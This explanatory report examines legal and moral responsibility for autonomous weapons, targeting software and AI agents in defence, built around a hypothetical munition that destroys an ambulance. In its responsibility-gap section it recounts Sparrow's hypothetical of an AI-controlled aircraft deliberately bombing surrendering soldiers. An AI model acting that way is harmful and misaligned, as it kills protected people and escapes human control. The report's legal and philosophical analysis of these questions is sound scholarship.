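# Government responsibility for autonomous AI in defence and security: the rules and the practice

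## What are autonomous AI systems in defence, and what is a government responsible for?

Autonomous AI systems in defence are weapons and computer programs that carry out part of a military or intelligence task without a person deciding each step. Some are decades old. Warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and Israel's Harpy drone has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s. More recently, armed forces have used software to help choose targets on land, analyse intelligence and operate inside computer networks. Governments buy these systems, decide when forces may use them, and are accountable in various ways when something goes wrong.

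### Three kinds of system

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further intervention by an operator. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses almost the same definition. It explains that the weapon's sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit a "target profile", a general description of the kind of object the user wants to hit. The user does not pick the particular object and probably will not know exactly where or when the strike will come. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous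 weapons, though the US directive excludes them.

States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting particular arms, have been working on their own definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a long argument in their expert group over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage". Each added function narrows the definition, because a weapon that relies on a human observer for identification might then fall outside it. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting.

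Target-selection software, which militaries often call an AI decision-support system, proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. The ICRC excludes it from its analysis of autonomous weapons because it does not fire weapons. The US directive does not cover it either, unless it is part of a weapon system. But if people approve nearly every target it proposes, the software has largely chosen the targets.

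Software agents are programs, usually built around a large AI model, that take a goal, break it into steps and carry them out using other software. An agent might search files and draft an intelligence assessment, or look for a flaw in a network and write the code to exploit it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of such agents for commanders in June 2026. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where agents that plan and execute military actions would fall in the directive's categories. The best-known American rules on military autonomy therefore deal mainly with weapons and hardly cover the other two kinds of system.

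### The loop, and the function inside it

People usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the American categories. In the loop corresponds to a semi-autonomous weapon system, which engages only targets or target groups an operator has selected. On the loop corresponds to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and out of the loop corresponds to full autonomy. The directive treats a supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon, so a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person can stop it.

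Terms such as "human in the loop" mislead when people apply them to a whole machine. A drone navigates, identifies objects, selects one and strikes it, and its software may handle only some of these functions. Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could correct their own flight after losing the radio link, but operators chose the final targets on their screens. The drones therefore had autonomy in navigation but not in target selection. The ICRC likewise holds that self-navigation, or locking on to a target somebody has already defined, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. American policy also allows the software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, prioritise selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, provided the operator decides which targets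 to select.

An order can also change the human role without any change to the hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that users run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Under the UN experts' working definition, however, a drone that can do the whole job alone would seem to count as autonomous even while a person approves every shot. The chair said at the experts' last session that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" and disregards the purpose of its design, according to a United Nations transcript that was produced by speech recognition and is not an official record.

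### The steps of a strike

Military planners divide a strike into steps, often called the kill chain. A common American version is find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software can help at each step. It replaces a human decision when the next step goes ahead based on its output without a person having to act.

| Step | What happens | What software can do | The decision it may replace |
|---|---|---|---|
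| Find | Sensors or analysts notice a possible target | Scan video, images and intercepted signals | What deserves attention |
| Fix | Staff establish where and what it is | Classify the object and give coordinates | Whether it is what it appears to be |
| Track | Sensors follow it | Match sightings over time | Whether it is still the same object |
| Target | Staff weigh military value against civilian harm, choose a weapon and seek approval | Rank candidates, pair them with weapons, estimate damage | Whether to attack this object, now, with this weapon |
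| Engage | The weapon strikes | Time the release, guide the munition | Whether to call the attack off |
| Assess | Staff check what the weapon hit | Compare images from before and after | Whether to strike again or report civilian harm |

An autonomous weapon changes the order of these steps. Its user makes the targeting decision before the weapon has found anything, and chooses a type of object rather than a particular one. Target-selection software keeps the order the same, but it can build a lot of hidden judgment into the first three steps, so the officer at the fourth approves a conclusion without seeing how it was reached. The last step matters for accountability because if the software that misidentified an ambulance as a troop carrier also assesses the strike, the record may show a destroyed troop carrier, and nobody will know to investigate.

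The American military expects the human role to shift. Bloomberg reports that a revised targeting manual, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, describes current practice as one in which "a human initiates actions" and envisions systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. That would move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the manual's discussion of the shift is in a chapter on the future of targeting, but the official's wording leaves the department wide discretion over which decisions count as "critical".

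### An ambulance in the box

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A unit learns that enemy armour is moving through a rural district. It releases a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it has something to attack. The munition is sent to strike military vehicles within a 5 km by 5 km area over 30 minutes, but it destroys an ambulance. Like many military ambulances, the vehicle is built on the same chassis as a troop carrier, and a heat sensor may not detect the red cross painted on its side. Under the directive, this is an "unintended engagement", the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend to hit.

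Suppose first that the munition is remotely piloted. An operator watches the video, mistakes the vehicle for a troop carrier and flies the warhead into it. One person selected that vehicle at that moment, and an investigator would ask what the video showed and whether the mistake was reasonable.

A semi-autonomous version could not work quite as the case describes. Under the directive, a general class of targets is not a "specific target group", and "military vehicles in this box" is a class. The operator would have to approve each vehicle the munition found, or choose a particular formation before release and let the munition home in on it. The munition would then hit the ambulance because the operator chose wrongly or because the seeker picked up the wrong vehicle nearby. Just Security raises a harder variant, in which a drone swarm is sent after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier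 and arrives to find it scattered. If the drones go looking for individual tanks, it is doubtful that any operator has selected those tanks. Sari (2026), a working paper by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so an AI agent that picked the vehicle and passed it to the munition would not make the weapon semi-autonomous.

Under supervision, the munition selects the ambulance itself and the operator can break off the attack. How useful this safeguard is depends on the operator's time and information. An operator with a clear picture and half a minute may save the crew, but one watching ten munitions, with a few seconds' warning from each, probably won't. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer intervene, however the weapon was classified at launch.

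Without supervision, the last human decision is the release. People chose the box, the half hour and the target profile, but nobody chose the ambulance as a target. The ICRC reads the law as requiring the commander to judge at activation whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period. That is difficult here because an ambulance travelling at 60 km an hour crosses the box in five minutes, and one that was 25 km away at release can still arrive before the time runs out. Checking the box beforehand therefore cannot ensure that no ambulance will enter it. If the time were cut to ten minutes, an ambulance more than 10 km away could not arrive in time, and choosing a box without roads would reduce the risk more. Such limits are conditions of engagement, which set out when a machine may act and what people must decide or check themselves.

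The case is also very different from how autonomous weapons are normally used. The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons operate where civilians are absent or kept out, and that a human supervises almost all of them in real time.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Arguments about the ambulance can go in circles because people use "responsible" in four senses.

A duty to act is something the government must do, such as training operators or carrying out a weapons review (a check, before use, that a new weapon can be used lawfully), and a government can breach it without harming anyone. Answerability is the obligation to explain oneself to an overseer, such as a parliament, an auditor or a superior officer. For example, the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Legal liability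 is the consequence of breaking the law: a state must repair the harm, or a court punishes an individual. Moral blame is the judgment that someone did wrong and deserves censure, and it usually depends on what the person knew and could control.

One of these kinds of responsibility can exist without another. A minister may have to explain the ambulance strike to parliament even though every check took place, and a state may be liable even though no soldier committed a crime. Philosophers who speak of a responsibility gap usually mean that a machine has caused wrongful harm and no person can fairly be blamed. Even if they are right, the government has the same duties and is just as answerable.

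Official texts tend not to specify which sense of "responsible" they use. The revised American targeting manual makes commanders "responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, Bloomberg reports. The draft that the UN experts discussed in March 2026 states that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, a line that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). That line does not specify which of the operator, the commander, the programmer and the minister is responsible.

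### Layers of rule, and the gaps beneath them

The highest rules on these systems are treaties, which bind the states that have joined them, and customary law, which binds states generally. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war still applies. Anews reported that a conference in November 2026 extended the talks for two years without settling whether new rules will be binding. Below treaties and customary law are statutes, such as the American defence acts that require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09, and to report any waiver issued under it. These reporting duties do not limit when a machine may fire.

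A ministry directive is an order from the ministry's leadership to its staff and forces, and the leadership can rewrite it without a vote in the legislature. Below the directive, doctrine sets out how forces should plan and fight, and rules of engagement set when, where and against whom they may use force in a given operation. Each layer can add to the restrictions above it but cannot remove them. For example, a commander can forbid unsupervised munitions near a hospital even where the law might allow them, but cannot authorise an attack the law forbids.

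Contracts do not fit well into the order, because a supplier can set limits on use that no law requires, and those limits bind only the parties to the contract. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 after insisting that humans should make the final decision to use force.

A gap between policy and practice can take three forms. People may ignore a written rule, as when the orders for the box require a check for medical traffic and nobody makes it. They may follow a rule only in form, as when an operator sits at the stop button but has too little time to use it. Or there may be no rule for what they do. If a software agent drew the box and set the half hour, the unit could comply fully with a directive on weapon systems and still have left the most important decisions to the software.

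Each form requires different evidence. Logs and orders can show that a rule was ignored. To show that approval was a formality, an investigator needs to know how long each decision took and how often the operator said no. Comparing the scope of the rules with the systems in use can reveal a practice that no rule covers. The ambulance crew's deaths do not establish any of the three, because a unit can obey sound rules in good faith and still hit the wrong vehicle. Outsiders also need to know what the rule was, which is often hard to find out. Bloomberg found in June 2026 that the most recent public version of the American targeting doctrine dates from 2018.

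## What does international law require of the state?

A state that uses an autonomous weapon in an armed conflict must obey the same law as a state that fires a howitzer. This is the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which consists of customary rules and treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977. Almost every state has joined the Conventions. More than 170, including Russia and Ukraine, have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not.

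Governments agree that this law covers autonomous weapons but disagree about how much it already settles. The United States told the United Nations in 2024 that existing law already provides the applicable framework. Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text that the UN experts adopted that month does not change the law. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes it as non-binding, and Turkey's delegate said, according to another United Nations transcript, that it creates no new obligations and does not prove what customary law requires.

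### Attacking something nobody has seen yet

The commander who sent the munition into the 5 km box knew a target profile, an area and a time window. The law of war imposes three main duties on that commander. Distinction requires directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires doing everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) points out that these duties bind people and parties to a conflict, not machines, and the ICRC agrees.

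The ICRC and the United States disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that each engagement is an attack that starts when the weapon is activated, because that is the last moment at which a human can judge whether the attack is lawful. The United States replies that the rules govern "attacks" and that merely activating a weapon might not be one. This reading leaves more room to treat the weapon's release as one step in a larger operation.

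Distinction is difficult with a target profile because an object's legal status depends on circumstances. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it, at that time, offers a definite military advantage. Tanks and radars nearly always meet this test. A lorry requisitioned by an army meets it while carrying soldiers but may fail it an hour later, though its shape and heat signature have not changed. The ICRC therefore considers it difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons lawfully against anything that is not military by its nature. It has similar doubts about attacks on people, since a sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it.

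The United States accepts attacks on targets unknown at activation if the commander intends to hit only military objectives and the weapon is reliable enough at identifying them. Its examples are an active protection system that shoots down incoming rockets and anti-tank mines laid in a mountain pass. Neither involves much civilian traffic. Where there is more, even a weapon with a low error rate can select many unlawful targets. If an area contains 10 troop carriers and 500 civilian vehicles, and the weapon's seeker recognises every carrier but mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles for carriers, it will flag 10 carriers and 10 civilian vehicles, so half of its targets will be unlawful. A commander therefore needs to know how much civilian traffic to expect as well as how the weapon performed in tests. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles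 could reasonably be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack.

To judge proportionality, a commander must forecast both the civilian harm and the military advantage of an attack. The ICRC wants every possible strike to pass the test, and would let a commander assess the advantage of several strikes together only when they form one finite attack, such as a raid on the radars of a single air-defence system. Under the United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the commander estimates the civilian losses expected from using the weapon, taking into account how well it selects its targets. This seems to allow a commander to count some misidentified civilian vehicles as incidental losses and accept them if the military advantage is great enough. The paper does not draw that conclusion, and it holds that a weapon incapable of distinction is always unlawful.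 The ICRC, by contrast, considers an attack indiscriminate if misidentification is foreseeable, whatever the military advantage.

The dispute over precautions is about which alternatives an autonomous weapon should be compared with. In the ICRC's view, a self-destruct timer or a sophisticated fuse does not by itself satisfy the duty, and a commander who chooses an autonomous weapon is not excused from a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. If a piloted munition could have done the job, with an operator looking at the vehicle before impact, the commander may have been obliged to use it. The United States argues that a reliable autonomous weapon might be more discriminating than artillery or a minefield, in which case using it could itself be a precaution the law requires. Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on which other weapons the unit could have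 used. If jamming made piloted drones useless that day, the alternative may well have been artillery.

A related question is how far a person may rely on the output of target-selection software. The United States gives three considerations: how often the software mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the person gives its output proper weight against other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. It would be unreasonable to strike without checking further when errors are common, the decision is not urgent, and other evidence contradicts the output. The test is sensible, but an officer can apply it only if someone has measured the error rate in similar conditions and told the officer the result.

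### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This treaty duty binds only parties to the Protocol. The United States denies that the duty reflects customary law, but says it reviews its weapons anyway and recommends that other states do the same. Turkey said in September 2026 that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations. A state outside the Protocol may therefore skip the review without breaching a treaty, but it still violates international law if it uses an unlawful weapon.

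A reviewer judges the weapon in its normal or expected use, while a commander judges one operation. The main question for an autonomous weapon is whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that no user could reliably direct it at a military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A weapon can pass review and still be unlawful to use at a particular place and time, so a useful review also sets limits on use. It is less clear whether target-selection software is a "means or method of warfare", since it fires nothing but does shape how forces attack.

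Legal reviews suit shells better than software, because a shell doesn't change after it is approved. If engineers update a munition's recognition software every two weeks, reviewers face 26 versions a year. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again when a modification changes its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. The United States likewise recommends checking whether a modification poses legal issues, and reviewing new ways of using an old weapon if they differ significantly from those already reviewed. Neither standard sets a clear threshold. A patch that improves recognition of tanks in snow might also change how the seeker classifies ambulances, and nobody will know until they test it. Delaying the patch also carries a risk, because the old version may contain the error that the patch corrects.

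Weapons that keep learning after activation are harder to review, because the software that carries out a strike may differ from the version the lawyer approved. The ICRC considers such a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot foresee how its behaviour will change. A state could avoid the problem by training the software between missions, freezing it before release and reviewing each frozen version, though this would require a great deal of testing.

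### From a strike to a wrongful act

When a state breaks one of these rules, another set of rules determines what it owes. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

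**Attribution.** Article 4 attributes to the state the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces and defence ministry. Article 5 adds persons and entities that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a contractor with legal power to run a military prison. Under Article 7, the state answers for both even when they exceed their orders. Article 8 covers anyone who acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in its 1986 judgment on American support for the Nicaraguan rebels, requiring the state to have effective control of the operation in question. Giving an armed group autonomous drones would not by itself make the group's strikes attributable to the state.

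The munition is equipment, so attribution still depends on the conduct of the people who approved, programmed and released it. Albader (2023) finds that there are always grounds for attribution when a state's armed forces deploy an autonomous weapon. The officials who accept a company's faulty code and the soldiers who use it are acting as the state, though the company itself normally is not.

**Breach.** The Articles contain no general requirement of fault, so whether fault matters depends on the rule in question. A state that uses a chemical weapon is in breach whatever its officers believed, and so is a party to the Protocol that fields a new munition without any legal review. The rules on attacks do depend on knowledge, because they refer to harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause and precautions that are "feasible". The state can break these rules without any soldier committing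 a crime, and a claimant does not have to name the officer who erred. But somebody in the state's service must have known, or been able to find out, something that should have changed the attack.

Albader writes that a state is always responsible for its own weapon malfunctions, while the United States maintains that unintended harm from accidents or equipment malfunctions is not, as such, a violation of the law of war. Albader's point is persuasive on attribution, since a state cannot disown its own munition, but it does not establish a breach. The American position is right about true accidents, but the words "as such" leave open whether there is a violation when a commander goes ahead despite a foreseeable malfunction.

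The relevant knowledge may also be spread across different parts of the state. A test engineer in the ministry may know that a weapon's seeker fails in heavy rain, while the commander has never seen the report. Judged alone, the commander acted reasonably, but the ministry is also an organ of the state, and its failure to pass on the warning is an omission attributable to the state. A state should not be able to plead ignorance of what its ministry knew, although this is an argument from the Articles rather than a settled rule about attacks.

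**Excuses.** The Articles list six circumstances that can excuse a breach: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. The most obvious excuse for a malfunction is force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply. A state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had assumed the risk. A government that chose to release a weapon with a known defect would have done both. Self-defence would not excuse the breach either, because a state defending itself lawfully must still obey the law of war.

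**Reparation.** A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing, offer guarantees against repetition if circumstances require, and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. The duty to stop is especially important for software, because every munition running the same version has the same flaw and grounding one crew would achieve little.

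Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict liable to pay compensation, "if the case demands", for violations of the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol. It also makes that party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, which many lawyers take to include acts outside their official duties. The idea dates from the Hague Convention of 1907. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it accepts responsibility for its forces in almost the same words. Article 91 requires a violation, so it does not make a state liable for every injury its weapons cause.

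### Two faults in the same seeker

Suppose trials had shown that after rain the munition's seeker mistook one armoured ambulance in twenty for a troop carrier. The ministry had the results, and it was raining when the unit released the munition. The strike is attributable to the state because soldiers carried it out. The state has probably breached its duty to take precautions, unless it was not feasible for the unit to wait, move the box away from the road or use a piloted munition. On the ICRC's reading, the attack may also have been indiscriminate. If the state is a party to the Protocol and its reviewers ignored the trials, it has committed a separate breach. The state has no excuse available and owes reparation.

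Now suppose that the whole batch had passed realistic testing, but one munition contained a flawed chip that no reasonable inspection would have caught. The flaw made its seeker identify every object as a troop carrier. Attribution is the same. But the ICRC requires commanders to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes and to consider the risk of malfunction, and this unit did both. The state probably did not breach the rules on attacks, in which case it needs no excuse and owes no reparation, though it could still make a voluntary payment. If investigators later trace the fault to a whole batch, the next release from that batch should be treated like the rain case, because the state now knows about the fault.

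The ambulance strike described in the previous section is closer to the rain case. The heat sensor's inability to detect a painted red cross is a known limit of the design, and the shared chassis is also well known. The proportionality rule adds little protection because its text mentions only harm to civilians, and a military ambulance crew are not civilians. The crew's main protections are the rule against attacking medical personnel and transports and the duty to verify targets.

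### Helping another state

If an ally supplied the munition, it may also be responsible. Under Article 16 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state that aids another's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that the aiding state must intend to facilitate the act, and lawyers dispute how strictly to apply this requirement. A supplier that had seen the rain trials, knew its ally was using the munitions on busy roads and kept sending them would find it hard to deny responsibility. A supplier that knew only that it was selling drones to an army at war would probably not be liable under Article 16.

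A state that supplies targets to an ally can be doing more than aiding it. If the state's own analysts run the software and pass on the coordinates, that work is the state's own conduct, and doing it carelessly may breach the state's own obligations. The Geneva Conventions also require states to "ensure respect" for the law of war, which the ICRC and many lawyers read as a duty to use their influence over allies. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its parties to transfer weapons that they know would be used in war crimes. A state's decision to license a private company's exports is an act of the state, even though the exports themselves are not.

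### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for and prosecute people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious war crimes, and to suppress other violations. Additional Protocol I adds that commanders must report breaches. States have to investigate to meet these obligations, but the duty is clearest where there are grounds to suspect a crime. No article of the Conventions requires an inquiry into every civilian death. The United States lists incident reports and investigations among the general practices that help ensure accountability, but does not present them as a legal requirement.

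Autonomous weapons fit this arrangement badly. A war crime usually requires intent or knowledge, as the next section explains, and a machine's mistake looks like an accident. A government can therefore decide that no crime occurred and decline to investigate, although only an investigation would have shown whether the seeker had failed in trials and who had read the results. The evidence may be better than in an ordinary strike. The United States observed in 2019 that weapons can automatically log their operation and flag unusual uses for review. Yet Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts' final text no longer refers to traceability, predictability, reliability or explainability.

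### Outside armed conflict

Police operations, border control and most counter-terrorism at home take place outside armed conflict, where human rights law governs the use of force. Membership of a hostile group is not enough to make someone a target. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), officials may use force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat, and autonomous weapons against people would probably be incompatible with these rules. A target profile can describe a man carrying a rifle but not whether he would put it down if an officer told him to. Human rights law also requires an effective investigation when state agents kill someone, a firmer duty than the law of war provides.

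The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons. The experts' final text of September 2026 is narrower. Human Rights Watch says it covers only the law of war, while an earlier version covered international law as a whole. Anews reports that the experts' new mandate for 2027 and 2028 also centres on the law of war. An eventual instrument may therefore offer little to someone injured by a police drone, although states keep their human rights obligations regardless.

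### Where could the ambulance crew's families sue?

*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility, even if it causes problems for individual responsibility. This is convincing on attribution, but some victims will still have no claim, because the flawed chip killed the crew without any breach of international law. Older weapons also kill by accident, but greater autonomy means more strikes that nobody can explain except as accidents.

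Even with a clear breach, the families would struggle to find a court. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The crew's own government could sue if the attacking state had accepted it, but it might not want to, and any award would go to the government. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct in the Congo wars, 17 years after finding it responsible. The International Criminal Court tries individuals and cannot hold a state liable.

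Courts in the families' own country will usually have to dismiss a claim against a foreign state. The International Court of Justice held in 2012, in a case between Germany and Italy, that state immunity covers acts of armed forces during a war, even where claimants allege grave crimes. The remaining option is the attacking state's own courts, but in the United States, the statute that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat activities in wartime.

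Germany's courts did hear such a case. In 2009 a German colonel in Kunduz, Afghanistan, called in an American air strike on two stolen fuel tankers. The strike killed dozens of people, many of them civilians, and relatives sued for damages. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claims in 2016, holding that German law on official liability did not cover military operations abroad and that the colonel had in any case used the information available to him. A relative separately complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Germany's criminal investigation, which the court found adequate in 2021. Germany had made voluntary payments of about $5,000 to affected families without admitting liability.

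The families in Kunduz at least knew who had ordered the strike and what he could see. To prove a breach in the ambulance case, a claimant would need to know which software version was in the munition, how that version had performed in trials and what the sensor recorded before impact. The defendant state would normally have all this information and could withhold it as secret.

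## Who answers when no person chose the target?

The ambulance crew's families would not learn from a finding against the state which person was to blame. If the munition itself picked the vehicle, perhaps nobody was. The claim that such cases leave a responsibility gap has a moral version, about who deserves blame, and a legal version, about whom a court could convict.

### The argument for a gap

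*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that people are justly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. The maker specifies how the device will behave, and an operator who uses the device as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from its specification, the maker is responsible.

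Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so engineers can only test it on examples. If it keeps learning in use, it changes after the tests, and because it learns by trial and error, its designer has to allow some errors. As a result, neither the maker nor the operator can predict a particular act. Matthias concludes that neither controls it or can justly be blamed for it. He thinks society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

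The weak step in Matthias's argument is the inference that someone who could not predict a particular error had no control. Drunk drivers cannot predict whom they will hit, but they are to blame because they knew the risk and took it. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, arguing that a good average guarantees nothing about a single case. Yet a commander who knows that a weapon misidentifies one ambulance in twenty as a troop carrier has good reason not to release it near a hospital. His argument is strongest where nobody could have known even the error rate, as with a weapon that continues to learn after release.

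In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. Killing people when no one can answer for their deaths, he writes, treats them "like vermin". He then imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He argues that the programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could not foresee. The commanding officer is not to blame either, because the officer's orders influenced what the machine did but did not determine it. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Since no one can justly answer for the deaths, Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical.

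This argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer accepts the risk of stray shells and is responsible for them. He puts the weapons of his day in that category. The munition that hit the ambulance also belongs there, because it matched sensor readings to a profile and had no reasons of its own.

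*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects even the futuristic case as incoherent, arguing that a machine cannot make genuine decisions and yet bear no responsibility for them. Sparrow's paper contains a possible answer in its example of child soldiers, who really do decide whom to shoot but are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison is a good one, but it also suggests a remedy. International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them in hostilities, so the recruiter is punished. States could likewise make it a crime to release a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

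### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) makes the argument in legal terms. It accepts that the state using the weapon could be held responsible fairly easily, and examines whether any individual could be. A crime requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. When a weapon that selects its own targets kills unlawfully, the machine performs the act but has no mind, and the people involved may not have intended a crime. Human Rights Watch concludes that people would be directly liable only if they deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime.

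Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, supports much of this. Unless another provision sets a different standard, a conviction requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The most relevant crime in the ambulance case is intentionally directing an attack at medical transport that displays the protective emblem, which a commander who wanted to hit troop carriers did not do.

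Recklessness lies between intent and carelessness. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I describes it as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016), a law article on accountability for autonomous weapons, treats recklessness as sufficient for a war crime, citing the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. By that standard, a court could convict someone who recklessly used a weapon in a city when the weapon could not distinguish civilians from military targets. But judges at the International Criminal Court have read the words "will occur" in its statute as requiring virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is normally not enough there. The accountability gap is therefore wider at that court than Crootof suggests.

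Suppose two ambulances cross the box on a wet day, and the seeker mistakes one ambulance in twenty for a target. The chance that it flags at least one of them is about 10 per cent. A commander who knew this and went ahead may have been reckless, but was far from certain to hit an ambulance. If a senior officer authorises 50 releases under the same conditions, the chance that at least one ambulance is flagged rises above 99 per cent. That officer knows that this is almost certain to happen, but not when or to whom. The law is unsettled on whether a court would treat such knowledge as an intention to attack an ambulance, but the officer's knowledge is much closer to what Article 30 requires than the commander's.

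Command responsibility looks more promising because it requires less than intent. Under Article 28, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But someone other than the commander must have committed a crime. A munition cannot form an intention, so it cannot commit one, and punishing it would be pointless. It may also act too fast for anyone to stop it.

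Human Rights Watch also asks whether one machine's error would put a commander on notice about every machine of the same model. It should, at least where the machines run the same software, because they probably share the fault. Command responsibility also still covers crimes by human subordinates, so if an operator knowingly sends munitions after ambulances and the commander lets it continue, the commander can be liable for the operator's crime.

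National law can go further. Crootof notes that American military law punishes deaths caused by culpable negligence, and that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecution for negligent war crimes. She opposes making negligence an international crime, because lethal accidents are common in war and "every commander would be a war criminal". This is a good argument against punishing simple carelessness, but a weaker one against punishing an officer who ignores a written warning about the seeker.

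### Four people behind one strike

In the version of the ambulance case where the ministry's trials had shown that the seeker failed after rain, four people might be to blame, but contributing to the strike is not enough to convict any of them. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) explains that a prosecutor must also show intent, knowledge or recklessness, which gets harder as the machine becomes less predictable.

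The operator launched the munition on orders and was watching it and nine other munitions. If the video clearly showed a red cross and the operator had time to break off the attack, letting it continue could be a crime. If the warning lasted three seconds, the operator could do very little and deserves little or no blame.

The commander chose the box and the half hour, and is the obvious person to blame. How much blame is fair depends largely on what the commander had been told. A commander who knew about both the rain trials and the ambulance traffic was reckless. If the commander knew only about the traffic, choosing a box with a road through it may have been careless. If the ministry never passed on the trial results, the commander cannot fairly be blamed for how the seeker performed.

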